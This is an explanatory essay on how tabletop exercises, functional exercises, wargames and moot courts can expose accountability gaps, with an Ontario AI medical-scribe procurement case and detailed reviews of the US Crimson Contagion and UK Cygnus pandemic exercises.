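# Tabletop exercises and moot trials for finding accountability gaps before AI systems fail

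## What an accountability gap is and how a rehearsal can expose one

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which people in assigned roles say how they would respond to an unfolding fictional event. In a moot court, participants argue a fictional case under real law, and the hearing ends in a reasoned judgment. Emergency planners and law schools have long used such rehearsals for training. Governments, AI companies and researchers now also use them to look for accountability gaps in how AI is handled. An accountability gap exists when a harm occurs or a decision is made and no one has to act, explain or compensate, because a duty, a power, information or a remedy is missing.

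### A wrong drug in the medical record

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In April 2025, Ontario, Canada, introduced a list of approved scribe vendors drawn up by its procurement agency, Supply Ontario. Before approving any vendor, the agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals check the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 systems later approved produced notes naming a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including blood tests and therapy referrals that no one had mentioned. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, and a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no pass mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still be approved.

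Those patients were fictional, but suppose the same wrong word entered a real chart, another doctor renewed the prescription from it, and the patient fell ill. Several organisations would be involved. In October 2024, ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* described such a chain of organisations in the United States, in which OpenAI developed the speech model Whisper, Nabla built a medical scribe on it, and clinics and hospitals deployed the scribe. In Ontario, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO) regulates the doctors who use these tools.

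The doctor is the first person responsible for stopping the error, by reading the note. But no rule required Ontario's doctors to confirm in the software that they had read it, and one careful doctor cannot stop a fault that affects every clinic with the same product. Removing the vendor from the list would not be enough either, because clinics may buy scribes that are not on it.

The duty to report is less clear. CPSO's *Advice to the Profession*, updated in August 2025, notes that no specific law or policy addressed AI, so any such duty would have to come from general health or privacy rules. AI-specific rules in other places would not necessarily cover the case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Under the EU's AI Act, a death must be reported within ten days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure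 within two, and other serious incidents within 15. The Act's definition covers harm that has happened, so it excludes a wrong drug that a pharmacist spots in time. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report, or 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger, but it concerns events such as loss of control of a model, and a scribe's error falls far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

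CPSO holds physicians "ultimately accountable" for their use of AI tools, but a doctor who must explain an error may lack the records to do so. Nabla told reporters that its tool erased the original audio for data safety reasons, which left no way to compare a transcript with what people had said. Canadian rules did not generally settle whether doctors had to keep such recordings, according to *AI Scribes* (2023), guidance from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which supports doctors in legal disputes. Under the same guidance, an injured patient could complain to the hospital or the regulator, file a human rights complaint, or sue. The scribe company might bear some of the cost, but its terms of use will often require the doctor to take responsibility for every chart entry.

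CPSO does not recommend products, but it refers doctors to Ontario's list of vendors, which it describes as meeting the province's privacy and security standards. Supply Ontario relied mainly on the vendors' own word that they met those standards, and 11 of the 20 had supplied no outside audit report. If the vendors' contracts follow the pattern CMPA describes, they return responsibility to the doctor.

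### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Here, responsibility means having a task, accountability means having to answer for how it was done, and legal liability means having to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. People often use these terms interchangeably. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, makes a similar distinction, although it also uses "responsibility" for a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

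The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, publishing a transparency report does not by itself make a company accountable, because it does not give any particular forum the power to question the company and impose consequences.

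Liability is only one of the consequences covered by Bovens's definition, which also includes informal ones such as a ruined reputation. A doctor who signs a note without reading it may have to answer to the regulator even if the patient never takes the wrong drug and has no loss to sue for. Conversely, a clinic may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though checking the note was never its manager's job.

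Bovens also named two difficulties that recur in AI cases. In the "problem of many hands", outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a bad outcome. In the "problem of many eyes", one actor answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. Courts often avoid the first problem by holding the whole organisation to account and leaving it to deal with its own staff. This works badly for AI scribes because the contributors are spread across separate companies.

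In this sense of accountability, actors answer for their conduct after the fact. Bovens added that actors who expect an unfavourable judgement often change course beforehand. A rehearsal uses this effect by putting the forum's questions to people while they can still rewrite the plan, the contract or the law.

### Five kinds of gap

Fragmented accountability was a main theme of a closed-door session in London in December 2025, part of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises the discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries. Its points had notable support but were not a consensus, and people who work on AI incidents are likely to think preparation inadequate. The report is useful mainly for the specific mechanisms it describes, which a reader can check against statutes and contracts. Together with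 the Ontario case, these mechanisms illustrate five ways accountability can fail.

An accountability gap can arise when a task has **no duty holder**. Ontario's government drew up a process for its own AI projects that runs from proposal to approval, followed by a tracking stage. The Auditor General found that the ministry in charge had not yet settled roles, guidelines or timelines for the tracking, so a project could pass every check and then go wrong with no one assigned to notice.

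An accountability gap can arise when two parties each have a plausible claim to the same duty, or when each can plausibly think it belongs to the other. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal obligations of its provider. The Future Society reports that the criteria remain contested and that companies further down the supply chain often cannot tell whether their changes meet them. If a bank retrains a credit model it bought and the model then discriminates, the bank and the original developer can each name the other as the provider.

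An accountability gap can arise when a body has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test powerful models, which companies hand over voluntarily. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw can warn the developer and its own government, but it cannot order anyone to withdraw the model. Regulators that have enforcement powers tend to lack the technical staff to use them. If the institutes were given such powers, companies might stop volunteering access.

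**An organisation can have a duty but lack the information or evidence to judge whether it has been met.** A lender rejects an applicant based on an AI-assisted credit score, and the applicant challenges the decision. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that has to explain such a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses in contracts typically keep developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace a fault to the base model, the later training or the way a customer used the product. Organisations may also depend on outsiders to notice a fault. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

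An accountability gap can leave an injured person without a remedy, even when the injury is proven. Most legal systems require a claimant to prove that a particular party was negligent, but a harm can arise from the combined choices of several companies, none of which was negligent on its own. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof with a presumption of causation, but withdrew it in early 2025. The resulting gap was under debate again in October 2026, when Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the case for new rules.

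Courts sometimes fill such a gap with existing law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That defence resembles the scribe vendors' insistence that doctors read the note. The comparison is limited because Google published the summaries as part of its own service, whereas a trained professional signs a medical note.

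Closing one gap can open another. When CPSO makes the doctor accountable for the scribe, it is clear who holds the duty, but the doctor has no evidence if the audio is gone.

### Four formats and what each can find

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a problem in a room or on a call, without operating anything. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* describes a fuller version in which a facilitator introduces one problem at a time through a written message, a video or a simulated telephone call. Planners call each of these an inject. The players work out a response from their actual authorities, plans and procedures, and their decisions shape what happens next. Someone then writes an after-action report on what the exercise found and what should change. Tabletops are good at exposing cases where no one holds a duty or several people claim it. For example, if six officials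 are asked who may order hospitals to switch off a faulty scribe, no one might answer, or two people might. The facilitator also tells players that they are in a no-fault setting, which helps them admit ignorance but makes the tabletop a poor test of how they would behave with their budgets or careers at stake.

In a functional exercise, organisations respond to a simulated event using their real command and communication systems. US emergency doctrine classes this format as "operations-based", and the California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* credits operations-based exercises with clarifying roles and finding resource shortages. A functional exercise is better than a tabletop for exposing duties that people hold on paper but lack the power or information to carry out. For example, a hospital manager at a tabletop may sincerely say that the vendor would send the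 logs, whereas in a functional exercise somebody has to ring the vendor and ask for them.

Wargames add opponents. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains that players make competing decisions and that rules or an umpire determine the consequences, which designers can script in advance or work out during play. A developer's team may hold back bad news from the regulator's team because disclosure would make it lose the game. Wargames can therefore reveal gaps that colleagues trying to be helpful may never encounter, because the gaps depend on conflicting interests. One example is a duty to investigate that relies on a rival's cooperation.

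A moot court starts after the emergency is over. Lawyers for the injured patient have to pick a defendant, name a legal duty, and show that a breach of it caused the injury. Lawyers for the clinic, the vendor and the developer argue back, and a judge has to decide. This is the format for finding harms without remedies, and it can also show that two parties have equally good arguments that the duty was the other's. It misses problems with evidence, because organisers usually supply facts that the parties in a real case might spend years disputing.

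The formats also cover different periods. A crisis exercise deals with the first hours or days after a failure, when somebody has to pull a product, warn patients and meet a reporting deadline, while a moot deals with a dispute that may come to court years later. A clinic that lets its vendor delete recordings in the first week greatly limits what a court can later establish. An exercise that ends when the system goes offline will miss this problem unless its injects include a lawyer's letter asking for the recordings.

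*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI co-hosted, proposed that states use tabletop exercises to find weaknesses in their emergency procedures. More than two years later, participants at the Athens Roundtable said that many organisations had still not tested their plans for AI incidents, whereas such exercises are mandatory in aviation and nuclear power. They wanted regulators to convene tabletop exercises and companies to hold regular drills.

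### What a rehearsal can prove

A single run of a rehearsal, meaning one group playing a scenario once, can disprove a ministry's belief that its plan covers every serious AI failure. Suppose experienced officials, with the real plan in front of them, reach a point where no one has the authority to act. If a lawyer later confirms that they read the rules correctly, the plan has a gap. The lawyer's check matters because players who do not know their own powers can find a gap that does not exist.

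A rehearsal that exposes an accountability gap does not show how often the gap would arise in practice. Designers often choose a scenario because they suspect a weakness there, and a gap that appears in every run may depend on a chain of events that almost never happens. A smooth exercise does not show that a plan is complete, either. Estimating frequency requires records of real incidents, or at least many varied runs with different players, and even those raise problems of sampling and validity.

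Ontario's test of the scribes was also a small rehearsal, using fictional patients as part of a real purchasing decision. It showed that most of the products could record the wrong drug, though two recordings were too few to show how often they would do so in a clinic. The evaluators wrote down the errors before any vendor was approved, but Supply Ontario still approved all 20. The Auditor General has since recommended minimum accuracy scores and a built-in step in which doctors confirm that they have reviewed the note. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the government said by August 2026 that it had acted on some of the audit's recommendations. The Auditor General's office checks progress after two years and after five.

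## Crimson Contagion: a lead agency without the power to lead

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise in which federal, state and local bodies responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. Less than six months later, HHS declared a public health emergency over Covid-19. Because the real event came so soon, the exercise's findings can be compared with what the same agencies then did.

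### Four days in August

The fictional virus was a new strain of H7N9, a bird flu, that spread from person to person. Tourists caught it in China and carried it home by air, and the first US case appeared in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later in the scenario, after the health secretary had declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccine did not match the new strain and could serve only as a priming dose. The scenario's forecast for the US was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths.

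HHS had worked up to this in stages. It held an internal tabletop exercise in January 2019, another with Chicago and the state of Illinois in April, and a two-day seminar for federal departments in May. Senior officials had already agreed at an earlier 90-minute tabletop that HHS would lead, with support from FEMA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the August exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. They were joined by 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and coalition regions, more than 100 private organisations in the health sector, and 15 tribal nations and pueblos. Over 35 operations centres took part. A simulation team stood in for organisations that had not joined, and evaluators compared the players' actions with those set out in the plans.

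### What the lead agency could not do

FEMA normally leads the federal response to a hurricane. Once the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, FEMA can draw on the Disaster Relief Fund and give other departments "mission assignments", which are instructions to do a particular job that FEMA pays for.

Presidential Policy Directive 44, issued in November 2016, allows an agency other than FEMA to lead the response to an unusual threat, and federal plans from 2017 and 2018 gave HHS that role in a pandemic. But the directive gave the lead agency no equivalent of FEMA's mission assignments. HHS could ask other departments to act but could not order them to, and it had little money to pay them.

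HHS reviewed the statutes that might have supplied the missing power. The Economy Act lets it request help from another agency and reimburse the cost, but HHS had no funds ready for this and could not request anything it lacked the authority to do or buy itself. The Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary take control of some emergency medical resources by agreement, but never military ones. It does not let HHS direct departments that handle a pandemic's nonmedical effects. A declaration under the National Emergencies Act only makes powers in other laws available.

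HHS therefore had a duty it lacked the power to carry out. If another department had failed to deliver in a real pandemic, Congress could have called the health secretary to explain, and the secretary could truthfully have answered that the other department did not have to follow HHS's instructions.

A 2003 homeland security directive also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a competing claim to the duty, because it still made the secretary responsible for coordinating federal operations. On the third day, the National Security Council, which advises the president, called a video meeting, and 24 of the 29 departments and agencies it invited took part. Players there did not know whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, or whether they would get their tasks through FEMA mission assignments or agreements with HHS.

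Even people who accepted that HHS was the lead agency disagreed about what that meant. Some thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led the medical response and FEMA managed the wider consequences. The players adopted the second reading, which should have left FEMA to decide non-medical matters. But FEMA kept asking HHS for guidance on them, and many of its requests were still unanswered when the exercise ended.

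### Money, factories and two briefings

The players estimated that manufacturing vaccine alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS's own emergency fund held little, and extra money from Congress can take two months or more. The Disaster Relief Fund probably did not apply. The Stafford Act's definition of a "major disaster" does not mention pandemics. Its definition of an "emergency" is broader, but presidents had used it for disease control only against West Nile virus, in New York and New Jersey in 2000. Even with a declaration, HHS expected the fund to help distribute medicine, not buy vaccine.

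Here too HHS had a duty without the power to carry it out, since it was supposed to secure supplies that it could not pay for. Funding was also a problem for states and cities. Chicago's health department estimated that closing the city's schools would cost about $40 million a week. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a part of HHS, advised states to delay opening schools, they were less willing to comply before they knew Stafford Act money was coming.

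The Defense Production Act raised a different problem, because players were unsure what it allowed. This 1950 law lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers and control the distribution of scarce goods, but players could not work out whether it would let them make companies produce vaccines and medical supplies in a pandemic. HHS's later report did not settle the question. One passage includes pandemic response among the activities the Act covers, while another warns that the Act's definition of national defence does not explicitly include health care resources. Officials can hardly be blamed for failing to use a power when the government's own lawyers and planners have not established that it exists.

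The rival briefings were a case of two agencies claiming the same duty. Senior officials had agreed, and confirmed at the May seminar, that HHS would write a single briefing for the National Security Council covering the whole government's response. HHS, CDC and FEMA staff met several times to prepare a template. HHS sent its briefing on the first day. On the second day, FEMA sent its own, in its usual format and to its usual disaster mailing list. Some of the information differed, and senior officials were unsure which version to use.

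### Why reading the plans had not been enough

Some of these problems were visible before the exercise. A lawyer who compared the 2003 and 2016 directives could have found the conflict, and participants in the earlier exercises had already been confused about the Stafford Act. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, fairly described it as having "confirmed" gaps in authority and funding.

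In the plans and earlier meetings, people had nevertheless agreed on the sentence "HHS is the lead agency", because nobody yet had to act on it. In August, FEMA's operations centre was running, and its staff had a template and a mailing list. They did what they did in every disaster, because the agreement had not changed their routines.

HHS and FEMA also tracked requests in separate computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff at one desk copied each request from FEMA's system into HHS's by hand, waited for an answer and copied it back. Several states sent questions that nobody answered during the four-day exercise, even after reminders from its control staff. A discussion would probably have missed these failures, because they appeared only when someone sent a message and waited for a reply.

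Some of the confusion came from the exercise itself. HHS acknowledged that by day 47 of a real outbreak, agencies would probably have sorted out the conference calls that confused the players, and that CDC had not used all its normal systems for sharing information. HHS also had an interest in the result. It designed the exercise, ran it and wrote the report, which recommended more authority for HHS and a $10 billion contingency fund for vaccines and other medical supplies. The gap in the directive is easier to trust than the $10 billion figure, because anyone can read the directive and check.

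None of the report's key findings is about compensation or other remedies for people harmed by a failed response. The exercise covered four days in the middle of an outbreak, when such claims would barely have begun.

### Who led in 2020

HHS led the Covid-19 response at first. It declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, two days after President Trump set up a White House task force that Vice President Pence later led. On 13 March, HHS and FEMA completed a Covid-19 version of the 2018 pandemic plan, which again named HHS as the lead agency. The same day, the president declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act and announced that HHS would stay in charge.

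That arrangement lasted five days. On 18 March, the president and vice president told FEMA's administrator that his agency would lead, and FEMA took over on 19 March. FEMA, founded in 1979, had never led a pandemic response before. HHS regained control of the operational task forces on 15 June.

FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), an assessment of the agency's own work up to September 2020, says Crimson Contagion identified the lack of a mechanism for coordinating the federal response. The White House task force had directed FEMA to lead using the Stafford Act's authority and money, both of which HHS had lacked in the August exercise. That closely fits the exercise's main finding, although FEMA's account does not establish why the president changed his mind.

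The switch also caused confusion. Senior leaders told FEMA's reviewers that the lines of authority were clear, but lower-level staff disagreed. Some knew of the 13 March announcement that HHS was in charge but had not heard about the change. The 2016 directive did not specify what happened to a lead agency's role after a Stafford Act declaration, so people kept calling HHS the lead agency. The task forces that HHS handed over had leaders from both agencies, and members could not tell whether the two were equals or one was the other's deputy. Some staff received conflicting orders. FEMA based these findings on hundreds of interviews and group debriefings and more than 7,000 survey responses, but it did not assess HHS's side of the response.

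Two other concerns raised in the exercise were about powers the government turned out to have already. HHS had thought a nationwide Stafford Act emergency unlikely, because a governor normally has to request a declaration. But the Act has an exception for emergencies that are primarily a federal responsibility, and the president used it. *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, a Congressional Research Service study by Horn and Lindsay, describes this as the first nationwide emergency declaration a president had made under the Act without waiting for requests. The first major disaster declaration for an infectious disease soon followed.

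FEMA was also able to use the Defense Production Act to keep medical supplies in the country and put federal orders ahead of others. *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes a $76 million agreement under the Act to help 3M produce another 78 million N95 respirators by October 2020. The players in August had been right that nobody knew how far these laws reached, but they had not shown that the laws fell short. A legal opinion might have resolved both questions before the pandemic.

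Players in the exercise also never rehearsed bringing Americans home from an infected area. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), when the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site in 2020, the HHS agencies there were unsure who was in charge. The federal plans also did not include a White House task force under the vice president. Some staff said this task force sent instructions directly to FEMA's task forces.

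### Was the warning ignored?

In March 2020, the New York Times article *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, which Pulse Uganda republished, revealed a draft of the exercise report and argued that top government officials had never given enough attention to what was known about the danger. The White House replied that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on flu vaccines.

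The dates make the charge hard to sustain about the final report. Kadlec signed its covering message on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. The World Health Organization learned of China's outbreak on 31 December, and the United States confirmed its first case on 21 January. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that the pandemic response had begun before they could act on the findings. No one could have expected Congress to rewrite the Stafford Act and create a $10 billion fund in those few weeks.

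But the agencies could have acted before the final version came out. HHS's October 2019 draft, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, already listed the conflicting authorities, the shortage of money, the doubts about the Defense Production Act and the duplicate briefings. Congress heard about some of the findings in December. Between October and January, HHS and FEMA could at least have agreed on a single mailing list and asked their lawyers about the two Acts.

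HHS also had little power to make others act. Its recommendations name the bodies responsible but set no deadlines, and HHS addressed some of the most important to Congress and the National Security Council, which it could not instruct. It restricted the report to people with a need to know. The full text came out in September 2020, after a freedom of information request, so for most of that year few outsiders could use it to question anyone.

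Evidence from the previous decade strengthens the complaint. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. It examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from those years and found 155 problems that crossed departmental lines, 54 of them in coordinating operations and resources. The sample was not representative, and GAO did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem. But it found that the departments had no routine way of reviewing the results together, so the same weakness could recur across exercises without anyone having to explain why. An exercise for the incoming Trump administration in January 2017 had a different weakness, which was that almost all the senior officials who attended had left by 2020.

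The pandemic did not close the main gap either. GAO noted that the White House's new biodefense strategy of October 2022 changed who oversees this work. In May 2023, GAO (2023) found that HHS still had not developed or exercised clear roles and responsibilities for a public health emergency.

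## Exercise Cygnus: lessons recorded and not carried out

In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a functional exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. British officials had more than three years to act on them before Covid-19, whereas the disease reached the United States within weeks of the final report on Crimson Contagion. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, traced what became of those lessons.

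### A pandemic in its seventh week

The exercise began in week seven of a simulated outbreak in which the virus affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The designers built the three days around four simulated meetings of COBR, the centre from which the UK government manages national crises. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services.

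The main conclusion was that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead lacked the capacity to expand. The health service planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed support to take them. Organisations had planned separately, and players relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of using the plans.

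Each organisation had its own duties, but no single document set out what each would do in a flu pandemic and how their work fitted together. This left an accountability gap between them. The first of the exercise's four headline recommendations was to write such a document, called a "concept of operations".

Public Health England finished its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) nine months after the exercise. In the introduction, its director for health protection cautioned that the lessons were not necessarily the agency's corporate position. He suggested that the appropriate organisations review them and assess whether to do anything more. An organisation that read this literally could decide that another organisation was responsible for acting on a lesson.

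### The committee and the board

Ministers had already considered the exercise in February 2017, when a sub-committee of the National Security Council met under the prime minister, Theresa May. She noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The sub-committee wanted officials to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home. The Inquiry found that the sub-committee did not refer to the exercise's main conclusion at the meeting.

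In March the work went to a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department co-chaired. The board reported to the sub-committee through two ministers. Its work plan, with a deadline of early 2018, covered hospital triage, adult social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft emergency law. It omitted all three ideas the sub-committee had raised in February.

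On paper, this arrangement met Bovens's definition of accountability because officials had a forum to answer to, but the sub-committee did not meet again after February 2017. In April 2018, when the programme was a year late, the two ministers wrote to the sub-committee's members that much had been achieved, that more remained to be done, and that a further update would follow in early 2019.

In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the national security adviser that the programme lacked resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Its staff had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. By January 2019 the Secretariat had paused everything except no-deal work and a few essential activities. According to a summary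 by NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, one official told the Inquiry that important flu work had ranked below preparing for a no-deal exit, which was then a real and credible threat.

No-deal planning explains the year without board meetings better than it explains the whole delay. The programme had missed its first deadline before the board stopped meeting, and the Inquiry concluded that it would have run late even without Yellowhammer. Moving staff was also routine for the Cabinet Office, which had done so for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. The flu work remained unfinished, but no-deal planning had real benefits. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer had helped the Covid-19 response because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The Inquiry also heard that no-deal planning had increased medicine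 stockpiles and improved officials' knowledge of supply chains.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the follow-up programme had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year.

Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, had no such structure. Its players dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, which grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. They asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a cost-benefit comparison of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and neither the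 briefing paper nor the comparison was completed. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

### Counting the lessons

The Inquiry gives no UK-wide count of lessons completed by January 2020, but it describes England's programme as two years behind schedule. Officials had drafted the emergency law and done some work on excess deaths, but they had not finished planning how health and social care would expand and had not revised the government's 2011 influenza strategy. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic struck.

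The UK figure comes from a progress table drawn up in June 2020, months into the pandemic, and released as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Officials counted eight of the 22 lessons as fully addressed. The other 14 were incomplete; the government had partly addressed six and was still working on eight.

Officials were generous in marking some lessons "complete". One lesson was to do more work on how hospitals would cope with a surge of patients. Officials marked it complete on the basis of two internal briefing papers, although in November 2019 the health service was still developing the guidance for its staff. Another was to hold regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers. According to the note beside it, these meetings were taking place as part of the Covid-19 response. Fewer than eight lessons may therefore have been finished by January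 2020.

Much of the unfinished work depended on other unfinished work. The concept of operations was to come last, after all four nations had agreed a new version of the 2011 strategy. The new strategy could not go ahead until the board had finished all its other work. In Wales, officials appear to have decided to do nothing until the UK board had updated the strategy. A delay in one project could therefore hold up several others, and the people responsible for those could truthfully say they were waiting for it.

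Work on social care was one of the projects that stopped. A Welsh part of Cygnus, held in 2014, had already identified adult care capacity as its most significant failing. After the 2016 exercise, officials completed a policy paper on the subject and, in February 2019, sent out a draft community care strategy for comment. The staff then moved to no-deal planning, and the second year's work, including guidance for care providers, was paused.

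The lesson on excess deaths had owners in seven parts of government, coordinated by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. In November 2019 the board heard that capabilities in some areas were probably well below what the plans assumed. Dividing responsibility among so many owners created Bovens's problem of many hands inside a single government.

### What nobody rehearsed

Even if the UK had carried out all 22 lessons, it would still have lacked much of what it needed in 2020. The Inquiry identified six limits of the exercises, half of which concern their scenarios. No exercise in any of the four nations simulated a new infectious disease on a pandemic scale, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus gave players no chance to stop or suppress the virus at the start of the outbreak. The UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*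 confirms that the exercise was not designed to cover preventing widespread transmission. Officials also rarely asked "what if" questions. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the country might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

One entry in the progress table shows how an assumption can hide a gap. The assumption in Cygnus was that British people abroad would come home only for medical care. "Repatriation" meant returning the bodies of the dead, and no one considered what would happen if borders closed and airlines stopped flying.

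In 2017 a Public Health England desk review of health measures at ports found a related problem that the exercise had missed. Responsibility was spread among several bodies, including the agency itself, Border Force, local authorities and the health service, and no document described how they should work together. The agency wrote a description of their roles. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme of port contingency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities, which was unfinished when the pandemic began.

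Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus, although councils, local responders and charities would have had to do much of the work in a real pandemic. The exercises also did not routinely consider health inequalities. Two expert witnesses reviewed material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

The last limit was secrecy. The distribution list for the Cygnus report included every local resilience forum, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn the report's conclusions until it obtained a copy in 2020, after another body had gone to court. It did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. The association's chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning. He was speaking with hindsight, but councils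 could hardly have planned for a measure that nobody had mentioned to them. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers were also unable to learn from Cygnus.

### Did the reports make any difference?

The Inquiry concluded that governments had concentrated on holding exercises and producing reports, which became "an end in themselves". In its view, the reports neither materially improved preparedness nor helped hold agencies and political leaders to account.

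The claim about preparedness needs some qualification, because some work was completed after Cygnus. The draft law written after the exercise became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The prison service reviewed its readiness and used the results during the pandemic, and Public Health England updated the list of social care addresses to which it would deliver protective equipment. But the exercise's main finding was about a shortage of capacity, and most of the completed work consisted of drafts, plans and advisory arrangements. These do not supply capacity, such as the staff needed to look after patients moved into care homes.

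The finding on accountability is better supported. The sub-committee had the authority to question the board, but it had stopped meeting. Councils, nurses and members of Parliament had reasons to ask questions, but without the report they did not know what the lessons were and could not ask about the 14 left incomplete. When an MP asked about plans to publish the findings, the department replied only that it did not routinely publish reports on exercises (Department of Health and Social Care, *Exercise Cygnus*). The Inquiry was more cautious about whether publicity would have changed the outcome, and called the lack of openness only a "possible" cause of inaction. Its other explanations were competing demands on staff, excessive bureaucracy and the loss of knowledge when people changed jobs.

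Despite this, the Inquiry judged that exercises are worth holding. It accepted that they are expensive, distract ministers from urgent business, and may simulate a different emergency from the one that comes. It did not quantify the benefits or drawbacks. Its judgement is plausible because Cygnus did identify serious weaknesses in health and social care, and the failure came afterwards, when the lessons were not carried out. But the value of an exercise then depends on the follow-up. Hancock's evidence points to a further danger, that a minister who hears that a board is dealing with the lessons may worry less than one who has never heard of them.

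### The remedies and Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. It also said that outside experts, working as a "red team", should challenge the planning, and ministers should check that departments act on the lessons. Each government should publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, naming the body responsible for each step. These documents should go into a single UK-wide archive. Governments should also report to their legislatures at least every three years on their preparedness, with deadlines for the recommendations they accept.

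The action plan most directly addresses what went wrong after Cygnus, because it gives outsiders a name and a date to ask about. The UK government's own *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* recognises that progress can stall when the people handling a lesson lack the authority to make changes.

The government accepted much of this but allowed itself more time. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) set out plans for a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030 and a trial of red teams. The government also promised to publish the findings of such exercises unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security, but warned that this could take up to 12 months. The UK government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance Executive Summary* recommends three months as the ideal. The government declined to create the independent statutory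 body that the Inquiry had wanted to oversee preparedness. It chose expert panels with outside chairs instead, and said it would publish their conclusions and what it had done in response.

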